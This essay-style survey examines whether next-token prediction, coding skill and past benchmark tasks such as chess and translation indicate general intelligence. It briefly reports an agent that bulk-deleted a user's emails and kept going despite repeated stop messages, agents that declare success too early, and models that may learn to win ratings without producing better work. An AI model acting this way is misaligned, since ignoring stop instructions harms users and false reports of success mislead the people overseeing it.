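Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the best-known version of the argument in March 2023, in a conversation with Jensen Huang described in NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023). His example is a detective novel with a complicated plot, many characters and many clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and announces the murderer's name, which the model has to predict. *Can LLMs Reason by Predicting the Next Word?* quotes him as saying that this takes "a fair amount of reasoning" about the characters' intentions and circumstances. In *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*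 (2023), a transcript of the talk, he calls text "a projection of the world" and concludes that a network that compresses it well must learn something about the process that produced it.

The example is a good one, but solving the murder would lower the model's loss very little. If there are eight suspects and the model finds them equally likely, its loss on the name is 3 bits. Solving the case would therefore lower the average loss over a novel of 100,000 tokens by 0.00003 bits per token. The model might also predict the name without reasoning, if its training text included reviews that gave away the ending.

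### One token in ten thousand

Suppose that one token in 10,000 depends on a hard deduction. Model A makes the deduction and gives the right token a probability close to 1. Model B can't make it and gives the right token about 1/1,024, which costs 10 extra bits. The two models are equally good on the other 9,999 tokens. The difference in their average loss is then

10 bits / 10,000 tokens = 0.001 bits per token.

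If A's loss is 3 bits per token, B's is 3.001, so anyone comparing the two would call the models equally good. But on an exam made up entirely of such deductions, A would get nearly everything right and B nearly everything wrong.

This helps Branwen's case, because a tiny improvement in the loss can reflect a great deal of reasoning. But a model could also gain the same 0.001 bits by predicting one token in ten better by 0.01 bits, perhaps because it had learned the names of more footballers. To find out which has happened, we would have to look at which tokens it predicts better or test its reasoning directly.

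Later research supports this distinction. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that average loss falls smoothly as models grow, while accuracy on individual tasks may rise, level off or fall, and suggests that averaging over tokens hides useful information. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) offers the possible explanation that models learn separate skills, such as how to continue a numbered list. If many skills each reduce the loss a little, average loss can fall smoothly even though models learn each skill suddenly.

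A proof that a perfect predictor must be intelligent would not show how much more training models need to learn the rare skills. *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026) argues that natural data contain rarer and rarer features, and that the smooth improvement of larger models reflects this pattern. If so, there is always more to learn, but each new feature helps with less of the text. *larger language models may disappoint you* considers the possibility that most of the abilities we care about come only with the last tiny reduction in loss. Models might then need 10 times as much computing power to become noticeably smarter, or 10¹⁰⁰ times as much.

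### Predicting a writer and being one

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that a model trained on human writing could become cleverer than the people who wrote it, because predicting text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists numbers that are the product of two primes, each followed by its factors. The person who made the list could choose 101 and 103 and multiply them to get 10,403. A model reading the page sees 10,403 first and has to find the factors. If the primes were hundreds of digits long, a computer could still multiply them easily, but nobody knows a practical way to find the factors from the product.

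Ordinary text contains milder cases. The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in an experiment, so predicting that section means predicting the experiment's outcome. A good predictor also has to foresee which mistakes a writer will make, which is harder than making them. Writers also spend hours on passages that GPT-4 had to predict one token at a time, with a limited number of computing steps per token.

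Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is harder than "being an actual human". Several people who replied to his essay objected that this compares a perfect score at one task with ordinary human performance at another, and does not show what a particular network will achieve. He accepted a more modest reading, that prediction keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability, which is enough to answer the claim that training on human text limits a model to human ability.

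But it also makes the loss a worse guide to general ability. Factoring enormous numbers and predicting a stranger's typos would both lower the loss, but a machine could do every intellectual task that people can without being good at either. Predicting text perfectly would be more than enough for general intelligence, which is why no machine is likely to do it.

### People against language models

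If people's general ability made them good at predicting text, they should have beaten the early language models. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) tested this in two experiments with passages from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

In the first, 60 people played a guessing game for $30 an hour. People are hard to compare with models mainly because a person can't assign probabilities to 50,000 possible tokens, so the players only had to name the most likely one. The website then showed the correct token, and the player guessed the next. The players made 18,530 guesses and got 29% of them right, while GPT-3 got 56% on the same data. Even GPT-Neo-125M, a model with less than a thousandth as many adjustable numbers as GPT-3, did better than every player. Practice didn't help much. Seven people guessed more than 500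 tokens each, which took about five hours, and they got between 26% and 32% right.

Some of the gap arose because some tokens are fragments of words, which people aren't used to guessing. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, about 62% of the total, the gap shrank considerably. Removing the fragments may not explain all of that change, because the filter also removed many rare names, which models know better than people do.

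The second experiment estimated people's perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 16, for example, means the predictor is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. Fifty-four people saw a passage with two possible next tokens and said how likely each was to be the real one. Enough of these comparisons give the probability a person assigns to the right token. If there were only three possible tokens, and someone thought the right one twice as likely as the second and four times as likely as the third, its probability would be 1/(1 + 1/2 + 1/4), or about 57%.

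To avoid asking about all 50,000 tokens, the researchers drew the alternatives from the smallest version of GPT-2 and corrected for this in the calculation. They collected 1,640 comparisons on 120 passages and estimated the models' perplexity in the same way. People again did worse than small models. This result is less convincing than the first, because the players could choose from only 11 probabilities and some found the scoring hard to understand. A person may also predict text well but be bad at stating probabilities.

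These models are now old, and nobody at the time thought they had general ability. Shlegeris and colleagues themselves noted that people wrote more coherent text than GPT-2. They explained that a writer needs only one good continuation, while a predictor has to estimate how likely each possible continuation is. Predicting web pages also rewards memorizing obscure facts, and a score averaged over all tokens gives very little weight to those that need careful thought.

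The experiment therefore counts against using an average human score as the mark of human intelligence. Small models had already outscored the people in these experiments on web text, yet they still lacked the reasoning that Branwen thought they needed to catch up with people. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) similarly concludes that a model that predicts text better than people may still be poor at planning, and that its advantage may come from knowing more facts.

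### The octopus and knowledge outside text

In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published a thought experiment that challenges the argument even for an ideal predictor. Two English speakers live on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on the islands and doesn't know English, but it is excellent at finding statistical patterns. After a long time, it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders in the other's place.

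The octopus handles small talk well. But when the islander describes a new catapult for coconuts and asks for advice about building one, the octopus can offer only vague praise. Later a bear attacks, and the islander asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so it can't invent anything useful. Bender and Koller conclude that nobody can learn meaning from the form of language alone, because meaning connects words to something outside language.

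One reply is that the octopus has seen only one pair of friends' messages, whereas a language model's training text includes camping guides, accounts of bear attacks and engineering textbooks. The model has never held a stick, but its training text may describe many ways to use one. Hutter had already argued that relations between words can carry a lot of information about the world, since novels describe which house stands to the right of which tree. He mentions Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf, as evidence that a person can learn from language without seeing or hearing. But Keller could touch things, so her case doesn't show what someone with no senses at all could learn from language.

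Mahoney replies that people may learn that the sky is blue by looking at it, but a blind person can learn it by being told. Some knowledge, such as how to swim or recognize a face, requires experience. He argues that no verbal test could examine such knowledge, so a machine that works only through text wouldn't need it.

This reply works for facts that somebody has written down. It works less well for knowledge that could be put into words but hasn't been. A shopkeeper may have learned that one supplier's "Tuesday" means Thursday, and that a certain regular customer complains just before she stops coming. "Should I order today?" is a verbal question, but no web page contains the answer. Published work also leaves out much of the thinking behind it. A mathematician publishes the successful proof and usually omits the failed attempts, although knowing when to give up on an attempt is part of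 the skill.

The octopus argument is mainly about understanding, whereas general intelligence as defined here concerns performance. The argument bears on performance to the extent that a system trained on text fails in situations unlike anything in that text. Bender and Koller chose the catapult as an example of such a situation. A model that can advise on catapults because it has read about them hasn't yet shown that it could cope with a device unlike any it has read about.

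### What training can find

Branwen had also doubted that the argument about a perfect predictor applied to one that engineers could build. He called the argument "logically impeccable" but said it had never convinced him before GPT-3. He had thought that learning to reason might take more text than exists, that networks might use all their capacity on surface patterns, or that they might need a different design. He changed his mind because GPT-3 could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its input, though nobody had separately trained it to do so. This was evidence that prediction could teach more than facts and grammar, but not that it would teach everything.

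Training can also give a model too much help, because each prediction during pretraining starts from the correct earlier tokens, even if the model would have got them wrong. Imagine a text that describes the way out of a maze in 20 moves. Choosing the right passage at the start requires looking ahead, but after that each move just follows the passage. A model could predict 19 of the 20 moves without learning to plan, and then fail when it had to find its own way out. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* attributes failures at planning to this kind of training, not to the design of the network.

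As with the 400-sentence contract, small error rates add up when a model works alone for a long time. Interconnects gives the example of a process with 1,000 steps. If errors are independent, raising the reliability of each step from 99.9% to 99.99% raises the chance of an error-free run from about 37% to about 90%. An improvement that is hard to see in the average loss can therefore determine whether a model is useful.

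It is also a mistake to say, as some critics do, that a language model can't reason because it is only a next-token predictor. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that this confuses how a system developed with how it works. Evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, but someone doing arithmetic isn't thinking about either. The essay cites research at the AI company Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts line breaks. Claude represents its position in the line as a point on a curve in a six-dimensional space, and compares it with the line's length by rotating such curves. Prediction training can evidently produce elaborate internal methods, but we have to check case by case whether it has produced one for a particular kind of reasoning.

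### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Current models are trained to do more than predict text. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) describes how AI companies first enlarged their networks and datasets, then turned to reinforcement learning, reasoning training and longer chains of thought (the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer).

Reinforcement learning directly addresses the problem of the rare token. In the worked example, a hard deduction affects one token in 10,000, so it has little influence on training. If developers instead train model B on thousands of deduction problems with answers a computer can check, it will fail nearly all of them, and its score will depend on the skill it lacks. This method works only if the model solves some of the problems, though even one in a thousand gives the training procedure something to reinforce. Pretraining is still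 important because it gets the model to the point where some attempts succeed.

Chains of thought also ease Yudkowsky's constraint that a model must predict on the fly what a writer took hours to compose. A model that can write out its working has more steps in which to find an answer. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* cites research in which tasks with several dependent steps were learnable only when the training text spelled out each step.

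After such training, the loss on human text is a poorer measure of ability. If most people who answer a certain question online get it wrong, a good predictor gives most of the probability to the wrong answer, while a model rewarded for correct answers should give it to the right one. The second model is more useful even though it predicts the web page less well. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay called the question of what a model trained only on prediction could do "academic in 2024", because developers were by then using so many other kinds of training.

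The original argument applied broadly because people write about almost everything, so a single training task covered almost every subject. In reinforcement learning, developers have to choose the tasks, and those that a computer can score cover far fewer subjects. Some hope that training on one kind of scorable task, writing code, will improve a model at everything else. Whether training on scorable tasks does this depends on how far skills carry over, which the argument from text doesn't address.

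Sutskever's remarks have become more cautious. In March 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that next-token prediction could surpass human performance, although he thought AGI would probably need something more than the methods of the time. In November 2025, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ilya Sutskever*, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". This is an opinion, not a measurement, but it comes from the person who popularized the detective novel example. If he is right, a model that has learned to name the murderer in thousands of novels may still do badly on a real case.

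## The argument from writing software to running a company

Some people in the AI industry expect the skills that models learn from programming to extend to everything people do on a computer, including management. Running a company is a hard test of this expectation, because managers do many kinds of work and may not learn for years whether an important decision was right.

### Who makes the argument

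The argument that a model good enough at software could therefore run a company is reconstructed here from several sources, and none of the people cited makes all of it. The sources are essays, interviews and product announcements, many of them by people who sell coding agents or invest in them.

Amjad Masad, the chief executive of Replit, comes closest to making this argument. His company sells an agent that builds an app from a typed description. In Platformer's *Replit’s CEO on building a company that can run itself*, an interview from mid-2026, he describes his plan for a "self-driving company". He thinks much of a chief executive's work is routing, or finding out who is working on what and passing information between people. Replit already has a bot that answers employees' questions about the business by searching its documents, databases and code. Masad wants to automate the routing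 so that people can spend their time inventing things, and he expects Replit to have more employees in three years. He also compares AI to a genius intern who is sloppy, has bad ideas and needs direction. These claims are weaker than the claim that a good programmer would make a good chief executive.

Eiso Kant is a co-founder of Poolside, which sells coding models to large enterprises. In an early 2025 interview with the World Economic Forum, he said that we now rely on people to achieve complex objectives such as building a company, and that AI will soon be able to take on such objectives too. He expected AI to match people at knowledge work in many fields within 18 to 36 months, or between about mid-2026 and early 2028.

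The boldest claim comes from *How I Built a Fully Autonomous AI Company Using Only Claude Code*, in which the pseudonymous blogger Ryu0705 reports owning a company whose chief executive is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and where no human makes decisions. The claim is unverified and conflicts with the blogger's own account, in which the owner approves or rejects the agent's proposals.

The reconstructed argument has four premises:

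- **Reach:** Most office work passes through computers, and code can operate computers.
- **Transfer:** The planning and self-correction that a model learns from programming carry over to other work.
- **Generality:** Writing software for a field requires understanding the field, so a system that could do all software engineering would have to understand every field.
- **Decomposition:** Running a company consists of tasks like these, so a system that can do each of them can run the company.

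The generality premise amounts to the claim that software engineering is AI-complete. The transfer premise supports only the weaker inference that skill at software makes skill at management more likely. An advocate needs only one of these two premises, along with reach and decomposition.

### What people mean by a general agent

Several writers already call coding agents general agents, or even AGI, but they mean different things. The independent developer Simon Willison (2026) makes a fairly modest claim when he calls OpenAI's Codex "a general agent harness disguised as a tool for programmers". A harness is the software around a model that lets it run commands and read the results. Willison also quotes Barry Zhang of Anthropic, who built a prototype showing that Claude Code was a general-purpose agent and concluded that it needed only a command line and a file system. A general agent in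 this sense can attempt almost any task on a computer, though it may do many tasks badly.

In its essay *2026*, the investment firm Sequoia Capital goes further and declares that AGI has arrived, and that coding agents are the first example. It defines AGI as "the ability to figure things out", which is a much easier standard to meet than doing every intellectual task a capable person can do. Sequoia admits in the same essay that agents still invent facts, lose track of what they are doing and sometimes confidently pursue the wrong course. It also has a financial interest in the matter. In *Partnering with Reflection*, it describes itself as the first partner of Reflection AI, a company that set out to reach superintelligence through autonomous coding.

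Hyperdimensional's *Among the Agents* calls coding agents "infant AGI" from a user's point of view. In one month, its author used them to send and track invoices, gather state bills about AI, predict American corn yields and replicate three machine-learning papers. This is good evidence that the agents are useful outside software. However, the author chose all the projects and says that people will still have to define what a good result looks like.

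Scott Wu runs Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. In Every's interview *Cognition’s CEO on What Comes After Code*, he said his statement that AGI is here was "at least a little bit facetious".

### How good models are at software

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, or added to a project's official version, in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said that it was writing all of Anthropic's code and that the company's output of code had grown eightfold since the start of the year (Fortune, 2026). According to a later Fortune article (2026), Anthropic itself considered the eightfold gain in productivity "almost certainly an overstatement", because lines of code measure volume rather than quality. All these figures come from Anthropic, which sells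 Claude, and nobody outside the company has checked them.

OpenAI has reported a similar experiment. According to Taktile, a small team spent five months building a product of about a million lines of code without typing any of it. The engineers set constraints, wrote down the project's principles and built the feedback loops that kept the agents on course.

Another much-discussed case is the port of Bun, an open-source program for running JavaScript. A port rewrites existing software to work in a different language or environment. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude for the port. Fortune warns against treating his success as a model for other businesses, since he is an elite developer who knows the project better than anyone else, so he could supervise the work unusually well. A port is also unusually easy to specify, because the old program shows what the new one should do, and engineers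 can run both on the same inputs and compare the outputs.

The best-known coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, has serious flaws. It consists of 500 problems from real software projects, and a model has to change a project's code so that hidden tests pass. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models most often failed. At least 59.4% of these, about 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. The research organisation Epoch AI discusses the audit in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) and now rates the benchmark as flawed.

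Faulty tests understate models' ability, while prior exposure overstates it. At least 16% of the problems are faulty, so a model could score in the high eighties or nineties only by passing some tests that reject correct work. It might do that by chance or by remembering the published fix.

Evidence from everyday use is mixed too. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) cites a study of programmers who recorded their sessions with coding agents. Only 44% of the agents' code remained in the versions the programmers saved. Code the agents wrote without supervision introduced security weaknesses at nine times the rate of human-written code. The participants were volunteers, so these figures may not hold for programmers in general.

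Together, these findings are strong evidence that models can write most of the code in large, real projects when skilled engineers choose the work and check it. They are much weaker evidence that a model could complete such projects without the engineers.

### Operating a company's computers

OpenAI's product announcement *Introducing the Codex app* describes the product's premise as "everything is controlled by code", and concludes that an agent that improves at code improves at all technical and knowledge work. The premise is largely right, since an agent that can write programs can query a customer database, fill in a spreadsheet, send emails and publish a web page.

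Code is also more flexible than a fixed set of tools. In *All agents will become coding agents*, Treybig gives the example of a system for examining images. If its designers give it only tools for zooming and panning, it can do nothing else. If it can write code, it can also sharpen the image, measure distances or count objects, even if nobody planned for those operations. The same holds in an office, where nobody can list in advance every operation an employee might need.

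But access to a company's systems is different from knowing what to do with them. A new employee with every password could change all the prices without knowing what they should be. OpenAI's conclusion that better coding makes an agent better at all knowledge work therefore needs a further premise about skill.

Some work also happens away from the computer. A manager may visit a warehouse, read the mood of a meeting or have lunch with a nervous client. An advocate can reply that an agent could hire people for physical errands, and that companies could move more of their conversations into writing. These changes would let agents do more, but slowly, and other firms may resist. Hyperdimensional expects companies that control valuable data or services to obstruct agents, because agents might turn their products into commodities.

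### Carrying skills over from code

Reflection AI's *A Path to Superintelligence* (2025) defines superintelligence as an autonomous system that does most cognitive work on a computer. It argues that a fully autonomous programmer would need advanced reasoning and the ability to improve its work repeatedly, and that these abilities "extend naturally" to other computer work. On this basis, the company originally planned to build a superhuman coding system and then apply the same blueprint to all other computer work.

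According to its investor Lightspeed, Reflection still works on autonomous coding but has since become a frontier lab, a developer of the most advanced general models. We can't infer from this change whether coding skill transferred, since a company may broaden its plans for commercial reasons.

Poolside also chose to start with code. Kant says this is because the internet contains people's finished work but little of the thinking behind it or the feedback they received while learning. Programming can supply that feedback, because running a program shows when it fails. Poolside therefore built a training environment from more than half a million real software projects, in which a model attempts solutions and learns from running them.

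In *Coding is a Meta-Task*, Miessler (2026) argues, without offering measurements, that coding is structured problem solving, so a model that gets better at coding gets better at solving every kind of problem.

Skill at writing software could plausibly carry over to running a company because both involve forming a guess, testing it and revising it. A programmer whose website has become slow might suspect the database, time its queries, find that they are fast and check the images instead. A manager whose sales have fallen might suspect a new competitor, compare regions with and without that competitor, find no difference and look at the last price rise. A model that had learned this habit from millions of programming problems might also use it on sales figures.

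The manager's test is much less reliable, though. The programmer can restore the old images and time the page again within a minute, but the manager can't rerun last spring at the old price, and any new trial will happen under different conditions.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has argued more generally that AI advances fastest on tasks whose results a computer can check, which include coding but not most strategy work. Suppose a model can attempt a programming exercise 1,000 times in a day and get a clear result each time. A company that tries a new pricing strategy every quarter gets 40 results in ten years, and each depends partly on competitors, the economy and luck. No training procedure could make up for having so few results and so much noise in them.

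People who sell coding agents accept some of this. In Sequoia Capital's *Replit CEO Amjad Masad on 1 Billion Developers*, Masad predicts that AI will become very good at tasks that appear often in its training data and at tasks for which developers can build a good reinforcement-learning environment. He expects this to produce a "functional AGI" that does many existing jobs. But he calls it "fundamentally not general" because it couldn't learn efficiently in a truly new environment, especially one without explicit feedback. A young company in a new market is very much that kind of environment.

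Sequoia's own example of an agent figuring things out shows how long it can take to learn whether a business task succeeded. A founder asks an agent to find someone to manage relations with software developers. The agent searches conference talks, checks which speakers have an active following online, and notices that one of them has been posting less and that her employer has just laid off marketing staff. After 31 minutes, it has picked her and drafted an email. The search is resourceful, but she may be posting less because she is on holiday, and even if she takes the job, the founder won't know for months whether she is good at it.

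One reply from advocates is that developers can create feedback where none exists, for example by training a second model to predict how experts would rate a plan, as Masad mentions, or by building a simulated market. Such substitutes are only as good as the experts or the simulation, and a model may learn to get high ratings without producing better plans.

The other reply is that a model doesn't need to practise strategy if what it learned from code carries over. People also run companies after seeing few clear results, relying on general knowledge and habits formed elsewhere. This reply is reasonable, but it assumes the transfer that the objection questions, and how much transfer occurs has to be tested by experiment.

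### Understanding every field

The idea that programming requires knowledge of everything else is older than language models. Charles Rich and Richard Waters, who worked on an automated programming assistant at MIT, set it out in *Automatic Programming* (1988) and *Approaches to Automatic Programming* (1992). They were criticising what they called the "cocktail party" account of automatic programming, in which a customer who knows nothing about programming writes a short request and a machine with only programming knowledge produces the software.

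Rich and Waters describe four people who work in turn to produce a new accounting system for a large company. A manager writes a short, vague request. An accountant turns it into detailed requirements, in terms that other accountants can judge. A systems analyst, who has to know a lot about both accounting and programming, turns the requirements into a technical specification. A programmer then writes the code. Even the programmer needs to know some accounting, or the system probably won't work. The job never passes directly from someone who knows only accounting to someone who knows only programming.

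A machine that replaced everyone after the manager would therefore have to be an expert accountant. If it also had to write software for hospitals, shipyards and courts, it would need expertise in those fields too. Rich and Waters thought such a machine was out of reach because AI was nowhere near this "superhuman performance". An advocate could argue conversely that if a model can write software for every field from brief requests, it must already have expertise in all of them.

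Rich and Waters also explain why a detailed request wouldn't remove the need for this knowledge. A bank might ask for a cash machine that accepts a card, checks a password and dispenses money. The request leaves out what the machine should do if the connection fails halfway through a withdrawal, how to protect the passwords from the bank's own staff, and hundreds of other matters. No request can cover everything, however long it is, so the programmer has to fill the gaps in good faith, by understanding what a bank would want.

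This argument is strong for a machine that does all of software engineering without help, just as Yampolskiy's reduction applied to a machine that could complete every programming assignment. But Rich and Waters observed that every real system either handles only a narrow field, requires the user to think like a programmer, or leaves part of the work to people. Current coding agents mostly do the last of these. They can discuss accounting, medicine and shipping with ordinary users, which is remarkable breadth by the standards of 1992. But engineers or customers still supply missing knowledge and catch mistakes, so an agent can succeed without having all the expertise itself.

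### Deciding what to build

The generality premise is plausible for the whole job of software engineering, which includes working out what the software should do and whether anyone needs it. But most evidence of success comes from well-specified changes that pass their tests, so the argument has the same gap as the one that moves from translating most sentences to translating all of them.

In OpenAI's demonstration of the Codex app, Codex built a racing game using more than 7 million tokens, and OpenAI says it acted as designer, developer and tester. But the opening request specified eight tracks, eight characters, three laps, and speed boosts of exactly 0.7, 1.1 and 1.5 seconds. OpenAI then kept the agent working with a rotating set of ten generic prompts, including one to find features that the "original" game had and the new one lacked. Building the game was impressive, but the agent didn't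 have to decide whether to make a racing game, who would play it or when it was good enough to sell.

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, describe knowledge work as a sandwich with three layers: deciding what to do, executing it, and delivering a result that someone has checked and will answer for. They argue that AI has compressed the middle layer and left the outer two largely intact. They cite a review of studies in which developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding. If coding took no time, a developer at the low end would finish a project only 1.1 times as fast, and one at the high end about 2.6 times as fast.

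Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence is a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. With AI agents, the developers wrote eight times as many lines of code but made only 30% more releases. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that human decisions and checks are still the bottleneck. This is reasonable, though the developers may also have made their releases larger, or written a lot of code that wasn't worth releasing.

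Other researchers describe software engineering similarly. *Human-AI Collaboration and the Transformation of Software Engineering Work* (2026) argues that automating the writing of code doesn't automate software engineering, because the hardest problems are in understanding, coordination and judgement. In MIT's *Can AI really code?*, Armando Solar-Lezama, the senior author of a study of tasks beyond code generation, says current tools show tremendous progress but there is still "a long way to go" before full automation.

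Cherny's direct reply, which he gave to Fortune, is that Claude was starting to come up with its own ideas for what to build next by looking at GitHub and the social network X. He said he often wakes to find it has already acted on several of them. Masad describes a similar loop, in which an agent collects requests from an app's users and the owner swipes left or right on each proposed feature.

These accounts show that models now take part in decisions, but not how good those decisions are. To judge that, we would need to know how many of Claude's ideas Cherny kept and whether users wanted the results. In Masad's loop, an owner who swipes away nine bad features out of ten is directing the product, even if swiping may look like a trivial contribution.

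Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain in charge of decisions even as models improve. They argue that once a company can delegate a decision to AI, its competitors can too, so the decision no longer gives anyone an advantage and people move on to harder ones. They also argue that society can choose to keep humans accountable through law and shared norms. These are good reasons to expect software engineers to keep their jobs, but weaker reasons to think a model couldn't make the decisions, because a company may keep a human in charge for accountability even when the model would decide just as well.

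### Tasks and companies

A model that could do every separate task involved in running a company might still be unable to run the company. Consider a company of ten people that sells scheduling software to dentists. Its largest customer demands a new feature, several small customers report that the software is losing appointments, and the company has enough money for three more months of wages. A coding agent might build the feature, fix the fault or prepare a budget if someone asked it to. But the company can't afford to do everything at once, so someone has to notice that the lost appointments threaten its reputation, and perhaps tell the largest customer to wait.

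An advocate can answer that setting priorities is another task that could be given to a model. That may be true, but it changes the argument, which assumed that running a company consists of tasks like those at which coding agents already succeed. Whether models can choose among tasks under uncertainty is part of the dispute.

Masad's picture of the chief executive as a router has the same weakness. A bot that can search every document will often move information better than a busy manager. But the manager of the dental company may know, without having written it down anywhere, that the largest customer always threatens to leave and never does. A company could record more calls and meetings so that a model could learn such things, but it would still miss some of what people tell each other only in confidence.

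Trust matters to customers too. A dentist who gives a supplier her patients' records may want to know that a person will answer the phone when something goes wrong. Despite his short timeline, Kant also expects people to want some conversations face to face, and he thinks patients who trusted a robotic surgeon would still want a human nurse.

The law imposes further limits. Reworked reports that a person still has to register a business and open its bank account. It claims that AI can run everything else, but calls the question of who is then in charge a legal grey area. The requirement for a person is little evidence about a model's intelligence, since a brilliant child can't sign most contracts either. But a person who has to take legal responsibility has good reason to inspect and overrule the model, so the company's success may not be due to the model alone.

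### Errors over many steps

Running a company is a long-horizon task, with many dependent steps and decisions whose results may appear much later. Small error rates compound, as they did in the 400-sentence contract. If launching a product takes 500 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time, its chance of making no errors is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, assuming that errors are independent and nobody can correct them. For a 90% chance, it would need to get each step right about 99.98% of the time.

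The result changes greatly if the model can find and repair its errors before the next step. If it repairs a share r of them, the chance of an uncorrected error at each step falls from 1% to 1% × (1 − r):

| Share of errors repaired | Uncorrected errors per step | Chance of none in 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 8% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 61% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 95% |

The model is equally likely to make a mistake in every row, so its success depends almost entirely on how well it can check its work. This helps explain why models do so well at programming, where tests reveal many errors within seconds and a programmer can restore an earlier version of the code. Cherny says Anthropic's automated code review catches "pretty much every bug". Even if that means 99% of them, the chance of avoiding an uncorrected error over 10,000 steps would be only about 37%.

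Companies have fewer such safeguards. A manager can raise a price again after cutting it, but customers will remember the lower one. A manager can't take back an insulting email to a supplier. Some errors stay hidden for months, and other decisions may come to depend on them in the meantime.

Willison reproduces an account by Summer Yue, who asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails she should archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation, and in doing so it lost her instruction to wait. The agent began deleting emails in bulk and continued after she sent several messages telling it to stop. She had to run to the computer to end it. The safeguard failed because it depended on the agent retaining her instruction.

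The table also assumes that checking is independent of the original work. If a model misunderstands what a customer wants, it may write the wrong program and then write tests that confirm the misunderstanding. Hyperdimensional reports that agents tend to declare success too early, and has them list every feature and how to verify it before they begin. That helps when someone can define success in advance, which is easier for an invoicing program than for a strategy.

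On the other hand, a company doesn't need 500 perfect steps. Successful companies hire the wrong people, misprice products and miss deadlines. If only one error in 50 is serious enough to sink the company, a model that is right 99% of the time and never corrects its mistakes has about a 90% chance of surviving all 500 steps. The 0.7% figure is therefore too pessimistic a forecast. Survival depends more on how often the model makes a ruinous mistake and whether it or anyone else notices in time, and a benchmark of short coding tasks measures neither.

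## Problems once thought to need general intelligence

The best-known tasks that people have taken as signs of machine intelligence include chess, translation, CAPTCHAs, Winograd schemas and the Turing test. Machines have now done all of them, at least in part, so we can check the claims about each task by looking at what else those machines could do.

### Chess

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had written one of the first chess programs, argued that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Their program was the first meant to imitate how grandmasters play, according to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's. Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*.

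In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He suggested that a program that could beat everyone would have general intelligence, and might refuse a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. Unlike a grandmaster, it examined about 200 million positions a second on chips designed for chess, and scored them with a formula that its engineers had tuned. Nobody can search chess to the end, since there are about 10¹²⁰ possible games by Claude Shannon's estimate. But a shortcut called alpha-beta search, which Newell and Simon helped to invent, lets a program look a useful distance ahead. Suppose the program has found a move that keeps the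 game level and is now considering another. If the opponent could answer the new move by winning a queen, the program can drop it without examining the opponent's other replies.

A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking eight moves ahead, four by each side, would mean examining 35⁸, or about 2.25 trillion, positions. This would take Deep Blue over three hours. If alpha-beta search tries the best moves first, the number falls to about 2 × 35⁴, or 3 million, and the time to about 15 milliseconds. John McCarthy, quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki, observed that chess programs depend on this limited branching.

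Deep Blue's victory refuted Hofstadter's speculation that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence, since Deep Blue couldn't discuss poetry or even play draughts. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) lists chess, draughts and Go among problems that researchers solved without substantially changing AI as a whole. It makes a partial exception for AlphaGo, the program that mastered Go, because its combination of self-play and reinforcement learning greatly influenced later research.

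### Translation

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and one of the first machine translation researchers, argued in 1960 that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible. In his example, a boy called John has been looking for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." A reader knows that the pen is a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Many languages have separate words for the two, so a translator has to choose. Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to work out that "pen" meant a playpen here.

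He thought good translation needed broad knowledge of the world, and considered whether a machine could be given that knowledge as well as a dictionary. He wrote that this would require a universal encyclopedia, and dismissed the idea as "utterly chimerical" because readers draw on more facts than anyone could list.

Engineers got around the second difficulty by having machines learn from examples. From about 2016, leading translation services used neural networks trained on millions of sentences paired with human translations. These networks could only translate, so anyone who typed in a question in French got the same question in English, not an answer. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, counts translation between hundreds of languages among the tasks that turned out to be relatively easy for machines. A system can evidently translate much ordinary text without general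 ability.

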